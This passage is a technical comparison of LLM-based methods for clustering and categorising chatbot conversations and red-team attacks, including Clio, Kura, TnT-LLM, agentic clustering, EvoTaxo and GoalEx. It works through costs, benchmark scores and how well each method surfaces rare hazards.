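The prompt also has no "none of these" option, so Claude has to place every cluster under a heading, however badly it fits. Tamkin and colleagues warn Claude against careless matches, such as putting a cluster about online harassment under "Technology" because both involve online platforms. But if the merged list has no closer heading, Claude still has to put the harassment cluster under one that fits badly. This is especially likely to happen with a new kind of hazard, because a heading exists only if Claude proposed it and then kept it when merging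 the list.

The advantage of a single parent is that every conversation counts once, so the shares of the top headings add up to 100% and an analyst can report them as a breakdown of use. If the prescription cluster could go under both forgery and drugs, the two totals would overlap. That would be fine for a safety team looking for everything connected with drugs, but confusing in a chart.

Clio also places the conversations on a two-dimensional map that doesn't depend on the tree's headings. It uses UMAP, an algorithm that reduces the 768 numbers to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The prescription cluster may therefore appear near other drug clusters even if Claude filed it under forgery. An analyst can colour the map by another facet, such as the concern score, to pick out suspicious clusters wherever they are in the tree. An analyst can also screen for conversations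 about drugs and run Clio on those alone. The tree would then contain only clusters about drugs, so its upper headings could be more specific.

### The preference for names that describe harm

The prompts for proposing and merging headings instruct Claude not to hesitate to describe harmful topics. Under these prompts, clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", because monitoring requires specific names.

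The preference probably helps most at the merging step. Suppose the proposals include "Give advice on relationships" and "Monitor a partner without their knowledge", and Claude has to shorten the list. Without the preference, it could reasonably merge them into the broader name, which would hide a base cluster about reading a partner's messages under relationship advice. The preference makes Claude more likely to keep the monitoring heading and put the clusters about tracking phones and hiding cameras under it. Someone reading only the headings would then see that the problem exists.

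Some harmless clusters may be mislabelled as a result. A base cluster in which people ask how to check their own phones for spyware could go under "Monitor a partner without their knowledge", if that is the closest heading on the list. These people would look like offenders, though they are more likely to be victims. The preference also seems to conflict with the prompt for proposing headings, which tells Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith.

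The renaming step may undo part of the effect. Its prompt encourages Claude to name harmful topics specifically but doesn't repeat the preference, and the new name has to cover every cluster under the heading. If the spyware checks are also under that heading, "Monitor a partner without their knowledge" might become "Advise on phone monitoring and privacy". Tamkin and colleagues do not report building a tree without the preference, so the size of the effect is unknown. A team could measure it by building trees with and without the preference from the same base clusters and counting the headings in each that name a harm.

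### What a run costs

The estimate of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues call a rough one, breaks down as follows.

| Step | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a facet | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Naming base clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Building the tree | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |

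The extraction figure covers one facet and uses the paper's assumptions of 1,000 tokens per conversation, 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token summary. Clio uses a separate prompt for each facet, so adding a second, such as the concern score, would mean processing every transcript again, at an additional input cost of at least $32.50.

The other two figures look too low. For naming, a million input tokens spread over the paper's assumed 1,000 clusters allows 1,000 tokens per cluster. But Claude reads 100 summaries per cluster, which is 10,000 tokens if each summary has 100, so the input would cost about $30, not $3.

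The estimate for the tree is even less accurate. With 1,000 base clusters and 100 middle clusters, Claude has to make 1,100 assignments, and the prompt handles one cluster per call. The 18,000 input tokens would allow about 16 tokens per call, which isn't enough for the instructions, let alone the list of headings. The 600 output tokens would allow about half a token per call, but Claude has to write brief reasoning and the full name of the heading. The estimate therefore can't include a call for every cluster.

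A more realistic estimate might include 500 tokens of instructions, 15 for each heading on the list, and 100 for the cluster's name and description. Each assignment would then need 2,100 input tokens in the first round and 750 in the second, for a total of about 2.2 million. With 100 output tokens per assignment, the cost would be about $8, more than a hundred times the paper's figure.

With both corrections, the run would cost about $84, not counting the much smaller number of calls that propose, merge and rename headings. That is still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation, and extraction still accounts for more than half of the cost. In their own benchmark, Kura's developers processed 6,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for around $2 in under seven minutes. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would cost about $33, but the model, the prompts and probably the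 length of the conversations differ from those assumed here.

### Clio in 2026 and its open copies

Anthropic still uses Clio. Its Societal Impacts team ran it on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). Clio still summarizes each conversation along a set of facets and groups them from the bottom up.

The models behind Clio have probably changed. Tamkin and colleagues planned to move it to newer versions of Claude as they appeared, and the facet tests in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* used Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet, and the model's initial answers matched theirs only 56% of the time. Ten conversations is a small test, but the result suggests that new facet questions need checking before they are run on a large collection. The paper's sample also left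 out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agentic products, so it wouldn't reveal hazards specific to agents.

Outsiders cannot run Clio itself, but they can use replications such as Kura, which is free under the MIT licence. Kura follows the same steps as Clio, with different settings. It summarises conversations, groups the summaries with k-means, names the clusters and nests them in a hierarchy.

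| | Clio (2024 paper) | Kura (default settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a base cluster | Secret; 100 in the cost estimate | 10 conversations |
| Summaries from inside the cluster, for naming | 50, at random | All of them |
| Summaries from outside the cluster, for naming | The 50 nearest | 10, at random |
| Average neighbourhood | 40 clusters | 12 clusters |
| Headings a cluster can go under | Any on the merged list | Only those from its own neighbourhood |
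| When the tree is finished | When the chosen number of top headings remains | When 10 or fewer headings remain |

Smaller base clusters may be better for finding hazards, because ten similar attacks are more likely to form their own cluster. But smaller clusters also mean more of them, and Kura would produce 10,000 from 100,000 conversations.

Kura builds a weaker tree because its code doesn't merge headings across neighbourhoods. Two neighbourhoods can each produce a heading for forged documents, and these stay separate unless a later round brings them together. If a cluster about reading a partner's messages lands in a neighbourhood about phones, it can only go under one of that neighbourhood's headings. This removes much of the benefit of having a model choose the parents instead of assigning them by distance.

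Kura also reduces the number of clusters more slowly. Its model may propose up to half as many headings as there are clusters in a neighbourhood. If it always proposed the maximum, 1,000 base clusters would shrink to roughly 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16 and finally 8, taking seven rounds compared with two in the example for Clio. The model may propose fewer headings, but with the defaults an analyst can't set the number of levels in advance.

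The Kura library also favors names that describe harm, for base clusters as well as for proposed headings. Like Clio, it requires each cluster to have exactly one parent.

Phylliida (2025, *Show HN*) announced another open replication, which runs models on the user's own computer. Phylliida used it with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, on about 400,000 conversations. The tool lets readers open individual conversations, since Phylliida wanted to analyse public data and had little need for the privacy features. A team that can't send its red-team attacks to an outside company might find this arrangement more useful than Clio's own. The announcement includes no test of how well such a small model assigns clusters to headings, so the team would have to check a sample by hand.

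## Drafting categories first and sorting texts afterwards: TnT-LLM and agentic clustering

TnT-LLM and agentic clustering reverse Clio's order, so the analyst's purpose can shape the categories before any sorting begins.

### Drafting and revising the list

Wan and colleagues start from the purpose-specific summaries described earlier. They divide the summaries into equal batches, of 200 in their experiments, and the model works through them in three stages.

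1. From the first batch, the model drafts a list of categories, each with a name and a description.
2. For each further batch, the model checks how well the current list fits the new summaries, notes the problems and possible remedies, and rewrites the list.
3. After a set number of updates, the model reviews the list for format and quality.

The prompts for all three stages repeat the analyst's purpose and can also set the number of categories and the length of their names.

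Suppose a team wants a model to draft at most ten categories of harm from a set of red-team attacks. After the first batch, the list includes "Fraud" and "Harassment". The second batch contains a dozen attacks about tracking an ex-wife or reading a neighbour's messages. These fit "Harassment" poorly, because the victims aren't supposed to notice, so the model adds "Secret surveillance of a person". If the list already has ten categories, the model has to merge or drop one, and the smallest is the obvious choice.

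Wan and colleagues compare this process to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, in which a program measures the error on a small batch of examples and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. In their notation, the list $\Theta_m$ after $m$ steps becomes

$$\Theta_{m+1} = \Theta_m - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\Theta_m),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the list fits the batch and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. This is only an analogy, since nobody calculates a gradient and the language model decides how much to change.

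The analogy fails for small categories. In gradient descent, many slight adjustments in the same direction add up, but a category can't be added to a list a little at a time. Wan and colleagues had about 5,800 summaries for drafting, enough for 29 batches. If 1% of them concerned secret surveillance, each batch would contain about two, and the model might reasonably decide every time that two summaries don't justify a category. It would then have read all 58 without creating a category for them. K-means processes all the summaries at once and could put those 58 in a cluster.

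Revising the list can also make it worse, so Wan and colleagues set some conversations aside. They showed a model summaries of these conversations with several versions of the list and asked it which version fitted them best. They ran the whole process ten times and kept the best result.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of the two models, kept exceeding the limit on the number of categories. It completed four of ten runs for one list and one of ten for the other, while GPT-4 completed all ten for each list. Both models date from 2023, and current ones probably follow such limits better.

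### Sorting the texts, and where embeddings come in

Wan and colleagues draft the list of categories without embeddings. They regard each text's summary as a substitute for an embedding, since it reduces the text to the features that matter, and they split the summaries into batches without clustering them. Clustering the summaries first and drawing a few from every cluster would make the batches more varied and give unusual attacks a better chance of being read, but this is not part of the published method.

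TnT-LLM does use embeddings when it sorts the texts. GPT-4 labels each conversation in a larger sample with a main category and any others that apply. A small classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns to predict these labels from the conversations' embeddings. The classifier needs little enough compute to label a whole collection, so GPT-4 has to process only the sample.

A conversation can have several categories, so a request for a forged prescription can count under both forgery and drugs, unlike in Clio's tree. GPT-4 applied categories more freely than people did. On 400 English conversations, it found about three quarters of the categories that people had chosen, for both intents and subjects, but people had chosen only 52% of the intents and 44% of the subjects that it applied. A safety team could probably accept this, because reading some irrelevant conversations is better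 than missing relevant ones, but the totals for each category would be unreliable.

The small classifiers did about as well as GPT-4 at choosing the main category. GPT-4's labels matched people's on the main intent in 65.5% of the conversations and on the main subject in 63.8%. Logistic regression on embeddings from ada2, an OpenAI model, scored 65.8% and 64.0%. The choice of embedding model mattered more for non-English conversations. Measured against GPT-4's labels for intent, logistic regression on ada2 scored 76% in English conversations and 73% in others, while the same classifier on Instructor-XL embeddings scored 75% and 62%.

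A classifier would have very few examples of a rare hazard to learn from. Wan and colleagues used 60% of 48,160 conversations for training, or about 28,900, so a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would supply about three examples. LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, probably did worse on their smaller categories. Its accuracy on intents was 64.2%, close to GPT-4's, but its macro F1, which gives every category equal weight regardless of size, was 0.54 against GPT-4's 0.64.

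### The Bing Copilot experiments

Wan and colleagues used Bing Copilot conversations from August to October 2023. Each week they drew 1,000 conversations for drafting the lists of categories and another 5,000 for sorting. After filters removed personal information and all harmful or inappropriate conversations, 9,592 remained for drafting and 48,160 for sorting. About half were in English. The model drafted one list of 10 intents and another of 25 subjects.

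For comparison, TnT-LLM also built cluster-first pipelines from the same materials. K-means divided the embedded conversations into 10 or 25 clusters, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized 200 random conversations from each cluster and wrote a name and description suited to the stated purpose. This resembles the base level of Clio, except that k-means worked on whole conversations instead of summaries, and the naming model received no examples from neighbouring clusters.

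Three of the paper's authors then rated 200 English conversations without knowing which method had produced which label. To test accuracy, they chose the better of two categories for each conversation, the assigned one and a random other from the same list. They also judged whether the assigned category was relevant to the purpose. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of about 0.48 for accuracy on both intents and subjects. For relevance, it was about 0.47 on intents and 0.38 on subjects.

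TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most of these comparisons, and again when GPT-4 rated about 2,000 conversations in many languages. The cluster-first baselines were competitive on subjects but not on intents.

The accuracy test is lenient, however. A rater choosing between "Food and Nutrition" and "Legal and Regulatory Information" for a question about how to make pizza will rarely make a mistake. Two near-duplicate categories would lower the score only when the random alternative happened to be the duplicate, which is one time in 24 on the list of subjects.

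Wan and colleagues also found that both lists covered more than 99.5% of the conversations, so at most about ten of the 2,000 went under "Other". This is less reassuring for someone looking for new hazards, because when categories are broad, unusual requests fit into them and "Other" stays nearly empty. One of the ten intents, "General Solution and Advice Seeking", would fit a request for advice on forging a prescription as well as one for advice on birthday presents.

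Neither list has a category for misuse, which is unsurprising after the filtering. The researchers also lightly edited the lists by hand before testing the sorting.

### From a flat list to two levels

Both Bing lists are flat, and Wan and colleagues don't report rerunning the method inside a category to get finer levels. Microsoft researchers later built a two-level taxonomy for *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office work. They ran TnT-LLM on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat and merged its categories with others that product managers had chosen. The top level has broad intents such as "Content Refinement", and the lower level has more specific ones, such as editing text. In describing the method, they don't explain which source contributed which level.

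GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified 175,274 prompts from one week of February 2026. It read one random prompt from each conversation, with three other prompts as context, and chose a top-level intent in one pass and a second-level intent in another. Information inquiry and content refinement made up almost 60% of the prompts, and text editing alone accounted for almost a quarter.

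Adding the product managers' categories makes sense, because ChatGPT users rarely ask for things like a summary of yesterday's meeting. But no Copilot conversations were used to draft the list. If employees were using Copilot to search colleagues' messages for private details, the list would have a category for it only if WildChat contained something similar or a product manager had thought of it. Otherwise those prompts would go under a harmless heading like information inquiry, or into the ambiguous and other prompts, which made up about 8% of the total, or around 14,000 prompts. Nobody could look through these, because Microsoft's privacy rules allowed only aggregated figures out of the system.

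### Agentic clustering

TnT-LLM follows the same sequence of steps for any set of texts. Löwe and Silcock replaced the sequence with an orchestrator, a language model that examines the work so far and decides which of five kinds of agent to run next. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions.

| Agent | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A random sample of texts | A draft list of categories, with supporting texts |
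| Synthesizer | All the drafts, and some of the supporting texts | One merged list |
| Auditor | Texts that the other agents have not used | A category or "none" for each text, with a confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Investigator | Texts that it searches for to answer one question | A recommendation, such as merging two categories or adding one |
| Critic | The list, and texts chosen to test it | A ranked list of problems, such as overlaps and gaps |

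The user can supply a range for the number of categories and describe the purpose. The orchestrator usually begins with six or seven proposers, which work separately and have different instructions. One might split categories finely while another merges when in doubt, or one might group by action and another by object. For the eight attacks in the earlier example, the proposers might find both the subjects of harm and the ways of framing a request. The stated purpose would help the synthesizer decide between them. The synthesizer keeps a category that only one proposer found, but marks it as less certain.

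The orchestrator can finish when the critic has no serious objections, the auditor has placed more than 85% of its random sample, and every category has a mean confidence of at least 4. It can also finish when the last two or three actions have brought no improvement. In both cases, every category needs at least five texts from the audits. If a category has fewer, the auditor looks for unread texts that resemble its description.

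Löwe and Silcock give an example from Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries. The synthesizer had made categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and new PINs, but none for customers who wanted to change a working PIN. The auditor could place these queries only with a confidence of 2 or 3, and the critic also identified the gap. The investigator searched the collection, found 40 such queries and recommended a new category. After the final sorting, that category contained 34 queries, all correctly placed. TnT-LLM's updates might also have caught the gap, but only if a batch contained enough of these queries, since TnT-LLM cannot search the rest of the collection.

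Once the list is final, a cheaper model reads every text alongside the category names and descriptions, and picks one category or "none". It is given no example texts, so the descriptions have to be good enough without them. For hazards, this means a team could apply the same definitions to next month's attacks without running the agents again.

### Results on seven benchmarks

On the seven collections that Löwe and Silcock used, k-means on embeddings from a recent OpenAI model was, on average, the strongest of the older methods. The table gives ARI scores for both methods when supplied with the correct number of categories, and for agentic clustering without that number.

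| Collection | Texts | Categories | K-means, correct number | Agentic, correct number | Agentic, no number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 3,080 | 77 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| CLINC150 | 5,500 | 150 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| MASSIVE-Intent | 2,974 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MASSIVE-Domain | 2,974 | 18 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GoEmotions | 45,446 | 27 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,331 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
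| StackExchange | 4,156 | 121 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Mean | | | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

When the correct number of clusters is supplied, the mean score is 47% higher than that of k-means. Much of the gap comes from CLINC150, a set of 5,500 requests to a virtual assistant. A thousand of them belong to no category, but k-means still assigns each one to a cluster. On the other six collections, the advantage is about 33%, which is still a clear lead, though the older methods' scores come from single runs.

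Someone looking for hazards doesn't know how many there are, so the last column of the table matters more. The most worrying case is StackExchange, which contains question titles from 121 forums. When they weren't told how many categories to make, the agents produced only 35, and their score fell below that of k-means with the correct number. A collection of attacks with many small hazards may look more like StackExchange than like the bank queries.

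The study doesn't compare agentic clustering with TnT-LLM, because Microsoft hasn't released the code. Its texts also differ a lot from those a safety team would have. In six of the seven collections, they average between 35 and 67 characters and are mostly harmless queries, such as requests to play music. Red-team attacks can be long and deliberately misleading, and none of these scores measures how well the agents would sort them.

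When Löwe and Silcock removed the auditor, investigator and critic, the mean ARI fell by only 0.01, so the proposers and the synthesizer account for most of the performance when their samples are good enough. The three checks mattered more when the researchers halved the proposers' samples. The numbers of categories in the synthesizer's first lists were then off by a total of 57 over the seven collections, and the checks reduced this to 19. This suggests that the checks would be worth having on an unfamiliar set of attacks, as a safeguard against poor samples.

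The method is expensive for small collections. At ordinary prices, drafting the lists with Claude Opus 4.7 for all seven collections would have cost between $224 and $292, and sorting with GPT-5-mini cost about $22, whereas the embeddings for k-means cost 39 cents. Löwe and Silcock instead ran the agents under a $100 monthly subscription, which they recommend. The agents read only samples, so the drafting cost doesn't grow with the collection, but they can easily miss a rare hazard.

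### Leftovers and small categories

An explicit category for texts that fit nowhere else is an advantage over k-means. In one run on CLINC150, the sorting model put 891 of the 1,000 requests without a category under "out of scope", along with 96 requests that did belong elsewhere, so most of the texts in that category belonged there. The other 109 went into existing categories, often because they resembled one. For example, a question about a credit card's cashback rate went under checking a rewards balance. A new hazard could be missed in the same way if it resembles an old one.

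Scores on CLINC150 varied widely over three runs. In one run, the agents treated the leftover requests as evidence of a gap in the list and made new categories from them, including trivia and household advice. The sorting model then put 711 of the 1,000 requests into categories, which lowered the ARI. This counts as an error on the benchmark, but it is what the agents should do when the aim is to find unlisted hazards, because that requires checking whether the leftovers have anything in common. A low ARI on CLINC150 is therefore a poor reason to reject a method for finding unlisted hazards.

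The agents can also remove small categories that are real. The StackExchange collection includes 19 question titles from a forum about EOSIO and 15 from one about Tezos, two blockchain platforms. The synthesizer made a category for each. Several audits found only one to four texts for each category, even when the auditor looked for likely members, and the investigator recommended merging both into a general category for blockchain developers. Löwe and Silcock acknowledge that the categories were real and that the agents treated the lack of recognizable titles as evidence against them. The same mistake with two kinds of fraud would leave an analyst with one broad heading for both.

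This doesn't always happen. In another case, an audit placed only two of five likely texts in a category for traffic reports. The investigator then found at least 16 suitable requests, so it kept the category and rewrote the description. The requests mentioned traffic explicitly, which helped, whereas fewer than half of the EOSIO and Tezos titles named their platform. Attackers often hide what they want, so their texts may be more like the blockchain titles.

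The requirement of five audited texts is also hard to meet in small collections. Suppose a team has 2,000 attacks and six proposers each read a different 200, which leaves 800 for the auditor. A hazard with ten attacks would have an average of four among those 800, so even if the auditor found them all, the agents would have to merge or delete the category. A hazard would need about 13 attacks to have five left on average. A team could lower the requirement or exempt categories that describe severe harm, but the published method doesn't include either option.

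In large collections, the requirement is easy to meet, but the samples are the problem, as with the earlier example of a fraud that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. With $n$ random texts and a share $p$, the chance that the samples contain none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If a hazard appears in 100 of a million conversations, six proposers that read 300 short texts each have about an 84% chance of seeing no example of it. For the 5,800 summaries that Wan and colleagues used for drafting, the chance is about 56%. Even if the sample contains an example, it is likely to be a single summary among hundreds, and a model is unlikely to make a category for it. Clio's k-means processes every conversation in the sample, so it could form a cluster from the hundred examples if their summaries were similar enough and k were large enough.

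Besides reading more texts, a team could screen for conversations with a high concern score. This would make the hazard a larger share of what the proposers read, although the screener might remove it too. A team could also run the proposers again on the leftovers alone. At 85% coverage, there could be 150,000 leftovers from a million conversations, and a hazard that fits no existing category would be almost seven times as common among them as in the full set.

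### Adding categories as new texts arrive

A list of categories drafted in January may not suit conversations in June. Running the pipeline again produces a new list, so the totals for the two months are no longer comparable. A fixed list keeps them comparable but has no category for anything new. Counts and colleagues used their fixed list of intents to classify more than five million prompts from June to September 2025, and could report that the share of information inquiries fell by 5%.

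*EvoTaxo* (Li, Ma and Ye, 2026) extends a taxonomy gradually by processing Reddit posts in chronological order. A language model first writes a small tree of topics and subtopics from the name of the subject alone. Every category has a definition and notes on what it includes and excludes. The model then reads the current tree for each post and can file the post under an existing category, skip it, or propose a new subtopic, a new topic with a subtopic, or a change to a definition. Filing and skipping take effect immediately, while proposals wait in a backlog until the end of a time window, such as a month.

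At the end of the window, the system embeds the proposals and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It groups proposals instead of posts because the model's wording is more uniform than that of Reddit users. At least ten similar proposals have to come together before the model considers a change. One pass of HDBSCAN compares only their meaning, and another also uses the time at which people wrote the posts:

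$$d = (1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{meaning}} + \lambda\,d_{\text{time}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{meaning}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, $d_{\text{time}}$ is the time between the posts as a fraction of the period that the group of proposals covers, and Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the proposals cover a year and two of them have a distance in meaning of 0.3, their combined distance is about 0.16 when the posts are a week apart and about 0.61 when they are eleven months apart. Similar posts therefore cluster more easily when they appear in a sudden wave than when they are spread over the year. In a Reddit community about US immigration raids, the system added subtopics on safety planning and community defence when protests grew in June 2025. A new scam that spreads within a week would leave a similar pattern in chatbot traffic.

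The model then reviews each cluster of proposals, rewrites it as one or more changes, and resolves conflicts between the changes. Proposals without enough support stay in the backlog, where later proposals can add to them. This addresses a weakness of TnT-LLM, in which a hazard with only two examples in each batch may never get a category. If a hazard led to three proposals in January, four in February and four in March, the system could add a category for it at the end of March.

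Li and colleagues compared their system, EvoTaxo, with a reimplementation of TnT-LLM on 15,846 posts from a community of opiate users. Both methods used GPT-4o-mini and produced 25 categories, but TnT-LLM's were all on one level. A separate classifier found no suitable category for 22% of the posts with EvoTaxo and 29% with TnT-LLM. Chain-of-Layer left only 16% without a category, though it used 40 categories. Without its time-based pass, EvoTaxo produced only ten categories and left half of the posts without one. Wan and colleagues reported that TnT-LLM left only 0.5% of Bing conversations without a category, but there the model that assigned the categories also decided what counted as "Other". Coverage evidently depends a lot on the texts and on how fit is judged.

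Two features of EvoTaxo would make it harder to recognize new hazards. Because filing takes effect immediately, a post that the model files under a loosely fitting category never reaches the backlog. The system also clusters proposals separately for each type of change and each place in the tree. If six requests for forged prescriptions led to proposals under "Forged documents" and six others to proposals under "Illegal drugs", neither group would reach ten, even though there would be twelve in total.

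### Splitting only the clusters that have degraded

Categories can also become too broad while keeping their names. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this problem at Oracle, a cloud computing provider. The system is cluster-first, with rules for keeping its clusters up to date. A language model divides each support chat into separate concerns, so a customer who asks about a crashed server and an unexpected bill counts under both. This keeps information that a single summary of the whole conversation would lose. The model then assigns each concern to one of seven service groups, such as storage or billing, and HDBSCAN forms clusters within each group. From 90,048 chats, the system extracted about 148,200 concerns and formed 614 clusters.

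When a new concern arrives, the system finds the five clusters with the nearest centres, and a language model chooses one of them or rejects them all. Concerns without a match go into a pool called "Others". After each round, a model checks whether at least ten concerns in the pool are similar enough to form a new cluster.

To decide whether a cluster has become too broad, the system first looks at its whole service group. It checks the silhouette score and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distances between them and is lower when clusters are better separated. If the silhouette score is below 0.5 or the index is above 0.5, the system calculates the average distance $C$ of each cluster's concerns from the centre, and compares it with earlier values:

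$$Z = \frac{C - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier scores. If $Z$ is 2 or more, a language model splits the cluster. All other clusters stay as they were, so their counts remain comparable. Pattnayak and colleagues ran the system for 90 days on 400 to 500 new chats a day. Their table lists 61 splits, although the text beside it mentions 46. With the splits, the quality scores stayed within 20% of their starting values, and without them, the scores kept getting worse.

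A small hazard inside a large cluster would probably not trigger a split. Suppose a cluster has 200 concerns at an average distance of 0.40 from the centre, and $\sigma$ is 0.02. If ten new concerns about a novel kind of fraud arrive at a distance of 0.60, the average rises to about 0.41 and $Z$ is roughly 0.5. $Z$ would reach 2 only after about 50 such concerns. The whole service group would also have to fall below the quality limits first, and one bad cluster among a hundred may not be enough. Only ten similar concerns are needed in the "Others" pool, so a new hazard would surface sooner if the model did not match it to an existing cluster.

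The system also merges near-duplicate clusters and removes inactive ones. A cluster becomes a candidate for removal if it has received nothing for 30 days and is very small, for example with fewer than ten concerns. A model then checks whether the topic is obsolete. Pattnayak and colleagues report that this process removed 12 clusters. Removing inactive clusters is sensible for customer support, where bugs get fixed, but a hazard doesn't become obsolete because nobody has asked about it for a month. The system archives removed clusters, so a safety team that adopted these rules could restore them, but it would do better to exempt severe harms from removal.

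## Stating the purpose of the grouping: goal-driven explainable clustering

The eight attacks about forgery and stalking have two correct groupings, one by subject and one by tactic, and an analyst can't tell from the texts alone which one is needed. Wang and colleagues make that choice part of the task, which they call goal-driven explainable clustering, or GoalEx. The input is a set of texts, a goal written in plain words, and the number of clusters, K. For a set of attacks, the goal might be to group them by the harm that would follow if the model complied. The output is K descriptions, each with a cluster. Each description must be a predicate, a statement that is true or false of any single text, such as "asks for help with forging a document". Its cluster should contain the texts for which it is true.

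The descriptions should relate to the goal, fit the texts in their own clusters and no others, and together cover most of the collection with little overlap. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for the task, Propose-Assign-Select, has one step for each requirement.

### Proposing and checking descriptions

A language model reads the goal and a random sample of texts, which can occupy up to three quarters of its context window, and writes eight candidate descriptions. The algorithm repeats this with other samples until it has 30 to 50 candidates.

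In the assignment step, a model reads one text and one candidate at a time and answers whether the candidate is true of the text, with instructions to answer "No" when uncertain. The answers form a matrix with a row for each text and a column for each candidate, and the selection step chooses K of the columns.

The algorithm runs for five rounds, and after each one it gives the texts that no description fits back to the proposer. Agentic clustering does not revisit such texts. On New York Times articles grouped by topic, five rounds reached an F1 of 70 out of 100, compared with 48 for a single round. On a simpler news collection with four topics, one round was enough.

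Only the proposing prompt contains the goal. The assigning model decides which texts each description fits without seeing the goal, and the selection step only counts those texts. If the proposer writes descriptions that don't serve the goal, neither later step can correct them.

### The selection loss

Let $m_x$ be the number of chosen descriptions that fit text $x$. Ideally, $m_x$ is 1 for every text. The loss for each text is

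$$f_\lambda(m_x) = \begin{cases} 1 - m_x & \text{if } m_x < 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } m_x = 1, \\ \lambda\,(m_x - 1) & \text{if } m_x > 1, \end{cases}$$

and the algorithm looks for the K candidates with the smallest total. A text that no description fits costs 1, and every description beyond the first costs $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues usually set to 0.5. They used 0.3 for two collections with many categories.

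Wang and colleagues illustrate the step with a matrix of five texts and four candidates. The table below keeps their ones and zeros but uses invented attacks.

| Attack | 1. Forging a document | 2. Tracking a person | 3. Breaking into a building | 4. Acting against an employer | Fits among 1, 2, 3 | Fits among 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out where my ex-wife lives | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
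| Fake a passport | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Get past the lock on my boss's office | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open my neighbour's back door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forge a sick note for my boss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With K set to 3, choosing candidates 1, 2 and 3 puts every attack in exactly one cluster, so the loss is 0. Choosing 1, 2 and 4 leaves out the neighbour's door, which adds 1 to the loss, and counts the sick note twice, which adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The fourth description is accurate, but its cluster overlaps with the others.

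With four candidates, a person could try every combination. Choosing 8 from 30 allows almost six million, so Wang and colleagues use integer linear programming, a standard technique for minimizing a sum when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The loss has a kink at $m_x = 1$, which a linear program can't contain, so they give each text a penalty $a_x$ with two constraints,

$$a_x \ge 1 - m_x, \qquad a_x \ge \lambda\,(m_x - 1),$$

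and minimize the sum of the penalties. Minimizing pushes each $a_x$ down to the larger of the two bounds, which is exactly the loss.

Removing the penalty for overlap by setting $\lambda$ to 0 lowered F1 from 87 to 74 on the four news topics and from 70 to 57 on the New York Times topics. A greedy procedure that selected clusters only to maximize coverage scored lower still, at 70 and 55.

Fixing K can make the optimizer choose a nearly useless list of descriptions. Suppose the candidates for 1,000 attacks include "asks for something harmful", which fits all of them. Eight specific descriptions might fit 850 attacks once each and miss 150, for a loss of 150. The vague description plus seven that fit five attacks each would miss nothing and count 35 attacks twice, for a loss of only 17.5, so the optimizer would return this second list.

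A milder form of this may have occurred on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles with 14 categories. In one run, the chosen descriptions included rivers, lakes and mountains, but none for artists or animals. Narrow descriptions overlap little with the others, so using them to fill the remaining places adds little penalty. Wang and colleagues also tried letting K vary, with a penalty of 10 for each cluster chosen. On DBpedia, this version chose 8 clusters instead of 14, and its coverage score dropped only from 62 to 59.

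### Topic, place and style

Wang and colleagues tested whether the algorithm could recover groupings that people had already made, and whether it could change the grouping when the goal changed. They used three existing collections and generated a fourth, SynGoalEx. Its 1,024 texts combine four topics, four languages and four writing styles in equal numbers, so the same texts can be correctly grouped by topic, language or style.

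They compared it with LDA and with k-means on embeddings from two models, E5 and Instructor. Instructor takes an instruction with each text, and they used a reworded version of the goal. They gave every method the correct number of clusters. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over three runs.

| Texts and goal | Clusters | Random | LDA | E5 | Instructor | Propose-Assign-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
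| AG News, by topic | 4 | 27 | 53 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| DBpedia, by topic | 14 | 11 | 51 | 72 | 82 | 71 |
| New York Times, by topic | 9 | 14 | 51 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| SynGoalEx, by topic | 4 | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| New York Times, by location | 10 | 13 | 40 | 55 | 54 | 76 |
| SynGoalEx, by language | 4 | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| SynGoalEx, by writing style | 4 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

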